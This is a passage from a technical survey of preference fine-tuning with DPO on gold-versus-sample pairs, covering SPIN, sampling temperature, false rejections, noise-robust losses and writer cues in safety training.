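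The SPIN experiment set the constant to 0.1 for its first three rounds, and its scores did not swing like this. Training presumably stopped far short of each round's optimum, since it ran for only two epochs at a very small learning rate. The later rounds also reused old pairs, which the formula doesn't account for. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to where a real run ends. It still explains why the researchers raised the constant to 5 for the last round, since they recommend larger values when the model is close to the gold distribution.

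In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a different group (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) finds related problems when labels come from preferences instead of from who wrote each answer. They study Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO with a simpler optimum, and let each round's model influence the next round's samples and reference. When the updates are strong and most samples come from the current model, training can oscillate if the preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). If the preferences have a strong, consistent order, the model can collapse onto a few extreme answers. They prove that training converges under milder settings, and they find similar behaviour in DPO.

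*SPACE* (2025) instead changes the loss, putting gold answers and samples into separate terms so that training no longer depends only on the margin between them. It adapts noise contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by telling its samples apart from noise. The paper proves that a model trained this way can reach the gold distribution and stay there.

### Sampling temperature

The rejected answers match the reference model's distribution only if the developer samples them at temperature 1. At other temperatures, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ no longer cancel, even when $\beta = 1$. Suppose the gold writers give answer A 60% of the time and the reference model gives it 20% of the time.

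| Sampling temperature | Share of A among rejected answers | Target probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 42.9% |

Sampling the rejected answers at a low temperature makes the model's less likely answers even rarer among them. A then looks more distinctive of the gold writer than it is, so the target gives it too much probability. A high temperature does the opposite. These figures were calculated from Theorem 4.3, not measured in experiments.

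The error can even reverse the direction of training, and a small $\beta$ makes it much larger. If the gold writers answer A 30% of the time and the model does so 20% of the time, training should make A more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rejected answers sampled at temperature 1, the target probability of A is 98.2%. At temperature 2, A makes up 33.3% of the rejected answers, more than its share of the gold ones, and the target drops to 5.1%.

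For answers longer than one token, the arithmetic is only approximate, because the temperature formula in the first section rescales the probabilities at each step rather than the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model answers just "Yes" half the time, and otherwise answers "No" followed by one of ten equally likely reasons. At temperature 0.5, sampling token by token still gives "Yes" half the time, because the two first tokens are equally likely. Rescaling whole answers would raise "Yes" to 91%, because each of the ten "No" answers is rare on its own. Low temperatures still generally favour common wording, but the exact target can't be worked out from the temperature setting.

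### Fresh samples at every update

The calculations so far assume that the developer samples once and then trains to the optimum. Pan and colleagues consider the other extreme, in which the gold answers stay fixed and the rejected answers come from the current model at every update. They show in Theorem 4.5 that DPO then comes close to ordinary SFT on the gold answers.

When $\beta$ is small, the implicit rewards are small too, so every pair's weight in the DPO gradient is close to one half. With equal weights, the downward push on the rejected answers averages out to zero. Suppose the model answers A 20% of the time, and consider the raw score from which it computes the probability of A. The log-probability of A changes at a rate of 0.8 as this score rises, and that of B at −0.2. Averaged over the model's own samples, that is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. Lowering each answer in proportion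 to how often the model gives it has no net effect. What remains is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

or SFT with a weak pull towards the reference model.

This is very different from the target with samples drawn once. Putting the current model in place of $\pi_l$ in Theorem 4.3 and solving again gives a resting point of

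$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{gold}}^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

If 60% of gold answers are A, the reference model answers A 50% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, training on fresh samples leads the model to answer A 59.1% of the time, compared with 98.3% for fixed samples. Fresh samples correct the overshoot because once the model answers A more than 60% of the time, A appears more often among the rejected answers than among the gold ones. Fixed samples don't provide this correction because they don't change as the model does. SPIN replaces its samples once per round, so it falls between the two.

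Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through SFT. They took about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several model answers each, and added answers from other models. They scored the answers with a reward model, sorted five per prompt into tiers from best to worst, and used the best as gold answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table below are win rates assigned by a judge model and corrected for answer length. The last row shows results with the same chosen answers but with the worst-tier answers as fixed rejections. All scores are averages of three runs.

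| | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO with fixed worst answers | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The second and third rows are close, as the theorem predicts. SFT alone gets 93% of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. But online DPO is slightly ahead on all five benchmarks, and it is ahead on four with a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. The two methods used different learning rates, so it isn't clear what the remaining difference means.

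The last row fits less well with the idea that rejected answers hardly matter. Training with fixed rejected answers from other writers beat SFT on the same chosen answers by about 3 points on both MMLU and IFEval and by 5 on TruthfulQA. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.5, because the cancellation works only for samples from the current model, but it means the result for online DPO doesn't carry over to preference data in general.

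### Chosen quality, rejected quality and the gap

Pan and colleagues' central claim is that the quality of the chosen answers matters far more than that of the rejected ones. They argue from Theorem 4.3 that two rejected distributions can differ a great deal and still give nearly the same target, if they differ only on answers that are rare in the chosen distribution. The experiments below use the same starting model, with UltraFeedback prompts and $\beta = 0.1$. The gap is the average difference in reward-model score between the chosen and the rejected answer.

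| What changed | What stayed the same | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers, from low to best | Worst answers rejected | 25.8 → 36.5 |
| Rejected answers, from high to worst | Best answers chosen | 33.6 → 36.5 |
| Better chosen answers | Gap of about 3.5 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen answers | Gap of about 1.4 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Gap, from 1.92 to 3.54 | Identical chosen answers | 31.6 → 33.0 |
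| Gap, from 1.34 to 4.51 | Identical chosen answers | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Improving the chosen answers helped much more than making the rejected ones worse. The average score of the rejected answers varied by 5.3 points in the second row, more than the 4.0 points for the chosen answers in the first, so a narrower range of rejected answers doesn't explain the difference. The last two rows are the cleanest test of the gap because only the rejected answers change, and they show gains of about one point.

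In the researchers' UltraFeedback results, AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval scores all improve slightly at every step as the rejected answers get worse, even though the researchers say that performance has no consistent trend as those answers get better or worse. Their Open Assistant 2 results don't show this pattern.

These experiments support the general lesson of Theorem 4.3 but not its formula. The researchers picked both answers in each pair by score from the same pool, so the draws were not independent, and most of the rejected answers came from models other than the one being trained.

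In a further experiment, they replaced part of the data with pairs that included the starting model's own answers, sampled at temperature 0.6. With high-quality chosen answers, replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% gave 39.2. GSM8K also rose by more than a point, while TruthfulQA fell by about two. With weaker chosen answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. The true gain may be even smaller, because the baseline scores match a run with low-tier chosen answers, but the average quality listed beside them is that of the medium tier, which scored 26.7.

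A gain of 4.9 points from a tenth of the pairs is larger than the whole effect of the rejected answers' quality in the table above, so who wrote the rejected answers may matter more than how bad they are. But some of the gain could come from better chosen answers. For each of these prompts, the model wrote eight answers and the reward model picked the best. If that answer scored above the original chosen answer, it became the new chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. The researchers describe the samples as rejected answers and list the same chosen answers for the mixed and unmixed data, which doesn't fit this procedure.

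### One gold answer per prompt

Theorem 4.3 requires the chosen and rejected answers to be independent for a given prompt. Gold-versus-sample data come closer to meeting this condition than most preference data, because the model generates its completion without access to the gold answer. However, SFT has usually trained the model on the same gold answers, which makes its completions resemble them. Rejected answers made by editing errors into gold ones don't meet the condition at all.

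A larger problem is that the theorem compares two distributions, while a typical dataset has one gold answer and one or a few samples per prompt. The gold answer is always preferred to the samples, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns the gold answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected answer a probability of 0. This model already minimises the DPO loss, so raising the gold answer's probability to 1 would not lower the loss further.

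The other 0.9 of the probability can go to any answer. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three answers, in which the single training pair prefers the first to the second and the reference model never gives the third. DPO's loss is equally low whether the model puts nearly all its probability on the first answer or on the third, even though the data contain no information about the third. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the reference model would put all the probability on the first. This result seems to conflict with Theorem 4.1 of Pan and colleagues, which states that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. But the theorem's proof adjusts each answer's probability separately, without requiring the probabilities to add up to one. In a real model, lowering the probability of a rejected answer must raise the probability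 of at least one other answer. DPO still has no direct way to promote a good answer that is missing from the data, as the theorem implies.

Labels prevent some of this when either answer in a pair can win. If every answer has some chance of winning, as under Bradley-Terry, a model that gives one of them zero probability incurs an infinite loss whenever that answer wins. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the optimal model then gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can produce. Gold-versus-sample labels don't protect sampled answers in this way, because one that differs from the gold answer never wins. Drawing more samples per prompt doesn't help, since the gold answer beats all of them.

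The theorem can still be informative because a language model doesn't learn each prompt separately. Ten thousand prompts with one gold answer each contain many examples of how the gold writer handles a calculation or an unanswerable question. The chosen and rejected answers form two overlapping distributions over such habits, and the two answers in the examples above can stand for "shows its working" and "doesn't". This reading is plausible for a short training run, but the longer a model trains on the same pairs, the more it can learn to separate the chosen answer from the rejected one in each individual pair, and the less the theorem applies.

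### SPIN's advantage over further SFT

If DPO on gold-versus-sample pairs has nearly the same target as SFT, SPIN's results need an explanation. One round of SPIN improved its starting model, while one more epoch of SFT made that model slightly worse. Chen and colleagues also found that SPIN kept improving as the data grew from 14,000 to 26,000 to 50,000 pairs, but second and third epochs of SFT on the full 200,000 dialogues added less than a point.

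SPIN differs from the experiment of Pan and colleagues mainly in that its starting model had already trained on the gold answers. Pan and colleagues chose prompts that were not in their model's SFT data, and further SFT raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 23 points. Another pass of SFT on texts a model has already seen mostly raises the probability it gives to those particular texts. SPIN also compares the texts with the model's current output, so most of the training signal goes to the habits in which the two still differ.

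SPIN's samples also stay fixed during each round. With a constant of 0.1, its target exaggerates whatever distinguishes the gold answers from the model's, which SFT does not do. If the gold answers are more careful or show more working, exaggerating this could well raise benchmark scores more than faithful imitation would.

A third possibility comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains a model to maximise it. Zeng and colleagues treat SPIN as a method of this kind. SFT trains the model only to continue text from the gold answers. In use, the model continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to a context that no demonstration covers. SPIN's rejected answers include such mistakes. Zeng and colleagues also point out that always preferring the demonstration is reasonable only if the expert data are high quality.

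SPIN's results are good evidence that a developer can get more out of demonstrations the model has already trained on, but much weaker evidence that pairs beat SFT on new demonstrations. The comparison by Pan and colleagues comes closer to testing the latter, and it found that pairs had an advantage on AlpacaEval 2 of 1.8 points on one dataset and 0.3 on the other.

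## When the rejected sample is as good as the gold answer

In some gold-versus-sample pairs, such as those with answers C and D in the jacket example, the rejected sample is at least as good as the gold answer. These false rejections are harder to correct than ordinary labelling mistakes because they all favour the gold answer.

### How false rejections arise

Many prompts have more than one good answer. There are thousands of reasonable names for a bakery, and the gold answer is just the one a particular writer thought of. A competent model's suggestion may well be as good, but the dataset always lists it as rejected. Samples can also be paraphrases of the gold answer. If the gold answer to a question is "Paris" and the model writes "It's Paris", DPO can only teach the model to leave out "It's".

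Some gold answers are weak because demonstrators made mistakes, and others may have gone out of date. The model's samples can also become as good as the gold answers, which is what SPIN aims for. Once the samples are better, training on the pairs can make the model worse, as in the previous section's example of a model that was right more often than its demonstrators.

### The difference from random label noise

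Research on noisy preference data usually assumes that errors are random. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard version, in which each pair starts with a label that follows people's real preferences, and the label is then flipped with a fixed probability below one half, regardless of the pair's content.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, work out what such flips do to DPO. If people prefer the first answer with probability $P^*$ and a share $\eta$ of the labels are flipped, the best DPO model predicts a preference of

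$$P^* + (1 - 2P^*)\,\eta$$

The table compares this with gold-versus-sample labels, for which the first answer is the gold one.

| True preference for the gold answer | After 20% random flips | Labelled by authorship |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 32% | 100% |

Random flips pull every preference towards 50% but never across it, so a model trained on enough such data would still put the better answer first. Labels based on authorship mark the gold answer as better 100% of the time in every row. In the bottom row, where most people prefer the sample, these labels are usually wrong, and collecting more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

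Calculating the flip rate separately for different pairs also shows the difference. In gold-versus-sample data, the rate is 0% for pairs where the gold answer is better and 100% for pairs where the sample is better. The overall rate may be only 20%, but the proofs that rely on a rate below 50% apply only if it is below 50% for each pair.

### The number of prompts affected

Suppose each sample has a one in five chance of beating the gold answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $K$ samples for a prompt beats it is then $1 - 0.8^K$.

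| Samples per prompt | Prompts with at least one better sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

The share of bad pairs is 20% in each row, but taking more samples spreads them across more prompts. With eight samples, a developer can't solve the problem by throwing out every prompt that has a false rejection.

The samples for a prompt are probably not independent, because a model tends to beat the gold answer on the same prompts, either because it is good at the subject or because the gold answer is poor. In the extreme case, every sample beats the gold answer on a fifth of the prompts and none does on the rest, so only 20% of prompts are affected however many samples the developer draws. With eight samples, the share of affected prompts in real data should fall between 20% and the 83% expected under independence. The closer it is to 20%, the more a developer gains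 from finding and removing the worst prompts.

### A blind audit

A developer can estimate the false rejection rate by having people compare a random sample of pairs:

1. Draw 200 pairs at random from the dataset.
2. Show an evaluator each prompt with its two answers in random order, without saying which one is gold.
3. Ask whether the first answer is better, the second is better or they are equally good.
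4. Count the pairs in which the sample won or tied.

If the count is 60 out of 200 pairs, the estimated rate is 30%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 200}$, or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. Halving the interval would take four times as many pairs. Recording wins and ties separately is also useful, because a pair in which the sample beat the gold answer does more harm than a tie.

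Evaluators make mistakes too, and at low rates these mistakes push the estimate up. If the true rate is 10% and evaluators misjudge a fifth of the pairs in each direction, they will report $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$. When the error rate $e$ is known, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\text{observed rate} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If labellers' mistakes were independent, the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported would mean each labeller was wrong about 16% of the time. An observed rate of 30% would then imply a true rate of about 20%, plus or minus 9 points. Having two or three people judge each pair reduces this uncertainty.

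The comparison is only blind if evaluators can't tell who wrote each answer. If the model always uses bullet points, they can recognise its answers, and their views about model-written text may affect their judgments. The audit should also report results separately for each type of prompt. An average of 30% could come from 5% on arithmetic and 55% on creative writing, which need different treatment.

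### Gold answers that lost to model outputs

This problem appeared early in machine translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Haoran Xu, Amr Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared the human reference translations in a standard dataset with translations by GPT-4 and by a 13-billion-parameter model. They scored all three with automatic quality models that don't need a reference. For translation into English, both systems scored higher on average than the human references.

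They responded by no longer giving the reference a fixed role. For each sentence, they scored the reference and the two machine translations, took the highest-scoring of the three as the chosen answer and the lowest as the rejected one, and left out the middle one. Their training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds an SFT term for the chosen answer:

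$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(q_w - q_l)\big) - q_w$$

where $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected answer.

The human translation could therefore be the preferred answer in a pair, the rejected one, or left out. The method replaces the assumption that gold answers are best with the assumption that the quality models score translations correctly. Part of the evaluation used the same kind of scores, which makes the reported gains somewhat less convincing.

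News summaries had the same problem. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated the reference summaries in two widely used datasets below those of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model. In one of the datasets, the reference summary was the article's opening sentence. When the researchers paid freelance writers for new summaries, people liked these about as much as the model's. The old references were weak because nobody had written them as demonstrations of good summarising, so this is evidence about cheaply collected gold answers, not about human writers in general.

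Both studies are old for this field, and current models are far stronger. For short factual questions, a model's accuracy roughly estimates the false rejection rate, because a correct answer is about as good as the gold one. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured this accuracy for several open models in *Beyond Reasoning*. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 63.5% of the questions in TriviaQA, 30.2% in Natural Questions and 5.4% in SimpleQA, which is much harder. A developer who paired gold answers with this model's most likely answers, without checking them, could expect false rejections at about these rates, although a sample identical to the gold answer does no harm. Accuracy also depends on model size. On Natural Questions, it was 21.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 34.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

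Liang and colleagues tested an open-ended task by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 2023 to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with the chosen ones in the dataset. The model's win rate was 63% after ordinary DPO and 79% after their own method. If GPT-4's verdicts are right, labelling those chosen summaries as better than new samples from either version of the model would be wrong more often than right.

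### Keeping only wrong answers

If a task has checkable answers, the developer can reject only samples that are wrong. For the jacket problem, checking for €50 leaves only answer A to reject. This removes the two false rejections, C and D, but it also removes the valid pair with B, which is correct but clumsy. The filtered data then have no pairs in which a clear correct answer is preferred to a clumsy one.

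Yang and colleagues used such a filter and also chose which wrong answer to reject. For each training question, they sampled 16 answers from the model and paired the gold answer with the most frequent incorrect one. A mistake the model makes often is worth correcting, but one that turns up once in 16 samples may be an accident. However, questions the model usually gets right tend to drop out of the dataset. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 samples will be correct, leaving nothing to reject.

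DPO on these pairs helped very little. Across three models and four sets of questions, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and at most 3, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 13 to 16 points. The researchers had removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training data, so learning the gold answers could not help directly. The result therefore suggests that a fixed set of pairs does little for a model's recall of other facts, but it doesn't show that the filter failed.

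The check can also be wrong. Exact matching fails correct answers that are worded differently, so the researchers used a large language model as the checker and compared its judgments with people's. In 100 answers from before reinforcement learning, the checker never accepted a wrong answer, but 11 of the 55 it marked wrong were correct. Without a filter, 56 of the 100 rejected answers would have been correct. Keeping only the answers the checker marked wrong would lower that rate to 20%, with a wide margin of error. Choosing the most frequent of these could raise the rate again, because if the checker keeps failing a correct phrasing that the model often gives, that phrasing may be the one chosen.

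Tasks whose answers are lists need a finer check, since a list can be partly right. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to read two accounts of an event and extract the clauses that agree, conflict or appear in only one account. A small 1-billion-parameter model supplied candidates for the rejected answers. The researchers compared each candidate with the gold list, discarded correct and empty ones, and sorted the rest by type of error:

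- an omission, which leaves out gold items
- a false positive, which adds incorrect items
- a replacement, which swaps gold items for incorrect ones

They then set the share of each type. For conflicting clauses, the targets were 45% replacements, 40% false positives and 15% omissions. Replacements were the most common type because they leave the list's length almost unchanged. If most rejected lists had been too short, the model could have learned to write longer lists without getting better at extraction. For the other two types, a rejected list could differ from the gold list by at most a quarter of its items, or by one item if the list was short. When the small model produced no suitable error, the researchers made one by editing the gold list, using other clauses from the same two accounts.

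This procedure depends on complete gold lists. In a check of 100 pairs of accounts, a human annotator found 182 conflicts, 14 of which were missing from the gold lists. A model that finds one of these 14 improves on the gold list, but the procedure counts the conflict as a false positive and may reject the answer for it. Few conflicts were missing here because the researchers had put unusual effort into their gold data.

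The DPO-trained models still did poorly, even though the pairs were labeled correctly. DPO lowered scores for conflicting clauses in three of the four models. It raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 5.6 points for agreeing clauses but lowered it by 4.1 for conflicting ones, while SFT on the same gold lists raised that model's scores by 19.3 and 28.1 points. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that two lists differing in only a few items give too weak a signal about which items are wrong. The errors also came from a different model, which may have contributed.

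For open-ended tasks whose answers can't be checked directly, a developer can use a judge to compare the two answers and drop the pairs in which the sample wins or ties. The new labels are then only as accurate as the judge. If the false rejection rate is 30%, this removes about that share of the data, mostly from prompts on which the model is already strong. The loss is usually worth it, since training on those pairs would help the model little or make it worse.

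### Raising the temperature

A developer can also reduce false rejections by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the samples worse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gives a common misconception 35% of the time, and gives each of fifty unusual answers 0.1% of the time. If each answer is a single token, temperature changes the samples as follows.

| Temperature | Correct (false rejection) | Common misconception | Odd answers |
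|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 20.1% | 53.6% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the false rejection rate by more than half. But the misconception, which is the mistake most worth correcting, also falls from 88% of the wrong samples to 27%. Most of the new rejected answers are ones the model would hardly ever give in normal use. Taking rejected answers from a weaker model has the same drawback. In longer answers, high temperatures also produce garbled sentences, which differ from the gold answer so obviously that the pair contains almost no information about quality.

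Sampling 16 answers at temperature 1 and keeping the most frequent wrong one works much better in this example. The misconception would appear five or six times on average, while any particular odd answer would almost never appear. Raising the temperature is mainly useful when no check is available, and a moderate increase is then safer than a large one.

### Noise-tolerant losses

Instead of removing bad pairs, a developer can change the loss so that they do less damage. Let $m$ be the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so that the ordinary DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability $1 - \varepsilon$:

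$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Chowdhury and colleagues show that this loss is biased under random flips, and propose robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Because of the change of sign, the errors cancel on average. If a label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected rDPO loss equals the DPO loss with the right label. Noisy labels still carry less information, so more pairs are needed. For a simplified class of models, the researchers prove an error bound proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels takes 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as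 many at 40%.

Liang and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if random flips leave its best model unchanged. DPO does not meet this definition, and rDPO is guaranteed to meet it only if the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to the true flip rate, which is rarely known. cDPO meets it only at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the loss is lowest at a margin of zero and the model learns no preference. For a pair in which everyone prefers the first answer, cDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ trains the model to predict an 80% preference if the labels are clean and 68% if a fifth of them are flipped. The definition is strict, since the better answer still comes first in both cases.

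Their own method, ROPO, adds a second term, $\sigma(-m)$, to the DPO loss with a much larger weight. This term cannot exceed 1, so a pair that the model strongly disagrees with has only a limited effect on training. Partway through training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To test it, the researchers reversed the labels on a randomly chosen share of pairs in existing preference datasets. The table shows the Mistral model's win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and against the chosen summaries for Reddit posts.

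| | UltraFeedback, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | Reddit summaries, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 |
| cDPO | 76.3 / 63.6 / 58.9 | 59.4 / 56.6 / 49.4 |
| rDPO | 87.0 / 84.5 / 83.2 | 62.4 / 54.4 / 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 |

The corrected losses were no better than plain DPO at 20% noise, and rDPO was slightly better at 40%. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports slightly more favorable results on a safety dataset, where cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%, but performance still fell considerably.

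These tests all use random flips, so they are weak evidence about false rejections. On a pair in which the gold answer always wins, the cDPO loss has its minimum at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 1.39 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and beyond that point it pushes the margin back down. The rDPO loss has no minimum on such a pair. Its gradient weight equals DPO's plus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, or 0.33 for the same $\varepsilon$, so it keeps pushing the two answers apart however large the margin gets. With random noise, pairs flipped the other way would push back, but gold-versus-sample data contain no such pairs, so rDPO is likely to make the damage worse.

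ROPO's filter has a better chance of catching false rejections. If most pairs are correct, the model may learn what good answers have in common, and a false rejection would then have a high loss. But useful pairs can have a high loss too. In a test with a Llama model on the Reddit data, about 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth were mislabelled, and the other 40% were good data. ROPO also adds some false rejections. For each prompt it drops, it samples three new answers, labels them all worse than both original answers, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. Many of those labels were probably wrong on the Reddit data, where the finished model beat the chosen summaries 79% of the time.

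Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption that every pair has the same flip rate. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the model finds them, and their implicit rewards. With $p = \sigma(m)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big)$$

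When $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.5 the gradient vanishes, and above 0.5 it reverses, so the model learns to prefer the answer labelled rejected, which is correct if the rejection was false. But $\varepsilon_x$ is hard to estimate. When labels are based on authorship, the gold answer wins every time, so the loss is lowest when $\varepsilon_x$ is zero and $p$ is one, as if there were no labelling errors.

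The missing information has to come from outside the dataset, and the audit can supply some of it. Suppose that in one category of prompts the gold answer won 70% of the comparisons, tied 10% and lost 20%. If a tie counts as half a win, people prefer the gold answer 75% of the time, and cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ trains the model towards that figure. In a category where the gold answer wins less than half the time, the developer should drop the pairs or replace the gold answers. Setting $\varepsilon$ separately for each category gets the category's average right, but every pair in the category still has the same target, whether its sample was excellent or poor.

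## When the chosen and rejected texts have different writers

Removing every false rejection still leaves a dataset in which one writer produced all the chosen answers and another produced all the rejected ones. Even when every label is correct, DPO can lower its loss on this data by learning to recognise the writer. It can also lower the loss while making the gold answers less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

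### Cues to the writer

Gold answers and samples differ in many ways that have little to do with quality, such as length, bullet points, tone and stock phrases. The strengths of the gold answer vary from prompt to prompt, but these differences recur in nearly every pair, so the training updates they produce add up.

A model might open 90% of its answers with "Certainly", which the gold writer never does. If training lowers the probability of that opening to 0.01%, the log-probability of a sample with that opening falls by 9.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the sample's implicit reward falls by 0.91. Even if nothing else changes, the loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to 0.338, and the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.29. Three such habits would lower the weight to 0.06, about an eighth of its original value, which leaves little gradient for learning about content.

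Models seem to be sensitive to who wrote a text. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) fine-tuned models on one kind of answer and measured how the probability of other kinds changed. The models treated all texts by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their meanings differed greatly. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the phrases a language model uses most act as a "fingerprint".

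### Safety training with one writer or several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the origin of the answers affects safety training. They used six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then with three epochs of DPO on 10,000 pairs. The prompts always came from SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related questions, and only the answers changed.

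The researchers then gave each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a failure. The averages below are calculated from the six models' results. A reward model picked the best and worst answers mentioned in the table.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average failure rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer from the original dataset | The trained model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
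| A larger model's | The trained model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Best from six models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Preferred answer from the original dataset | The other answer in the dataset | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of the trained model's own | 14.3% | 1–29% |

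Pairs written entirely by the trained model gave the lowest failure rate for all six models. The first and fifth rows are the most useful to compare because they have the same chosen answers. Replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the model's own more than doubled the failure rate, so poor chosen answers can't explain the increase.

False rejections could also explain these results, as well as writer cues. The labels in the first three rows depend only on who wrote each text. The models had already been through safety training, so some of their samples were presumably sensible refusals, and DPO would have trained the models away from those. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model pairs in which a reward model picks the winner. Results for those versions would help separate the two explanations, but the full table of safety results omits them. The table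 also has no row for the models before DPO, so the experiment can't show whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

The results give little support to the abstract's claim that data from several models improve performance on general tasks. When the researchers repeated the comparison with general prompts from UltraFeedback, each model's average over five benchmarks varied by no more than about two points. TruthfulQA was an exception. There, pairs with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen texts beat self-generated pairs by 4 to 11 points on every model. On MMLU, the same pairs did equally well or up to 6 points worse. These benchmarks are largely multiple-choice tests, so a change in how a model writes would hardly affect the scores.

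### Separability

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to test how easily it could distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Its scores clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap when GPT-4o's answers were paired with the model's own, but overlapped considerably for self-generated pairs. The DPO loss likewise fell almost to zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the self-generated pairs.

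Across all the models and datasets, pairs of intermediate separability gave the safest results. The researchers suggest that very separable pairs let the model rely on superficial features, while nearly inseparable pairs may contain too little information about safety or have contradictory labels.

They also tried to find the feature responsible, starting from a dataset with a failure rate of 51%:

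- Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers gave 49%.
- Removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols, gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated as equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

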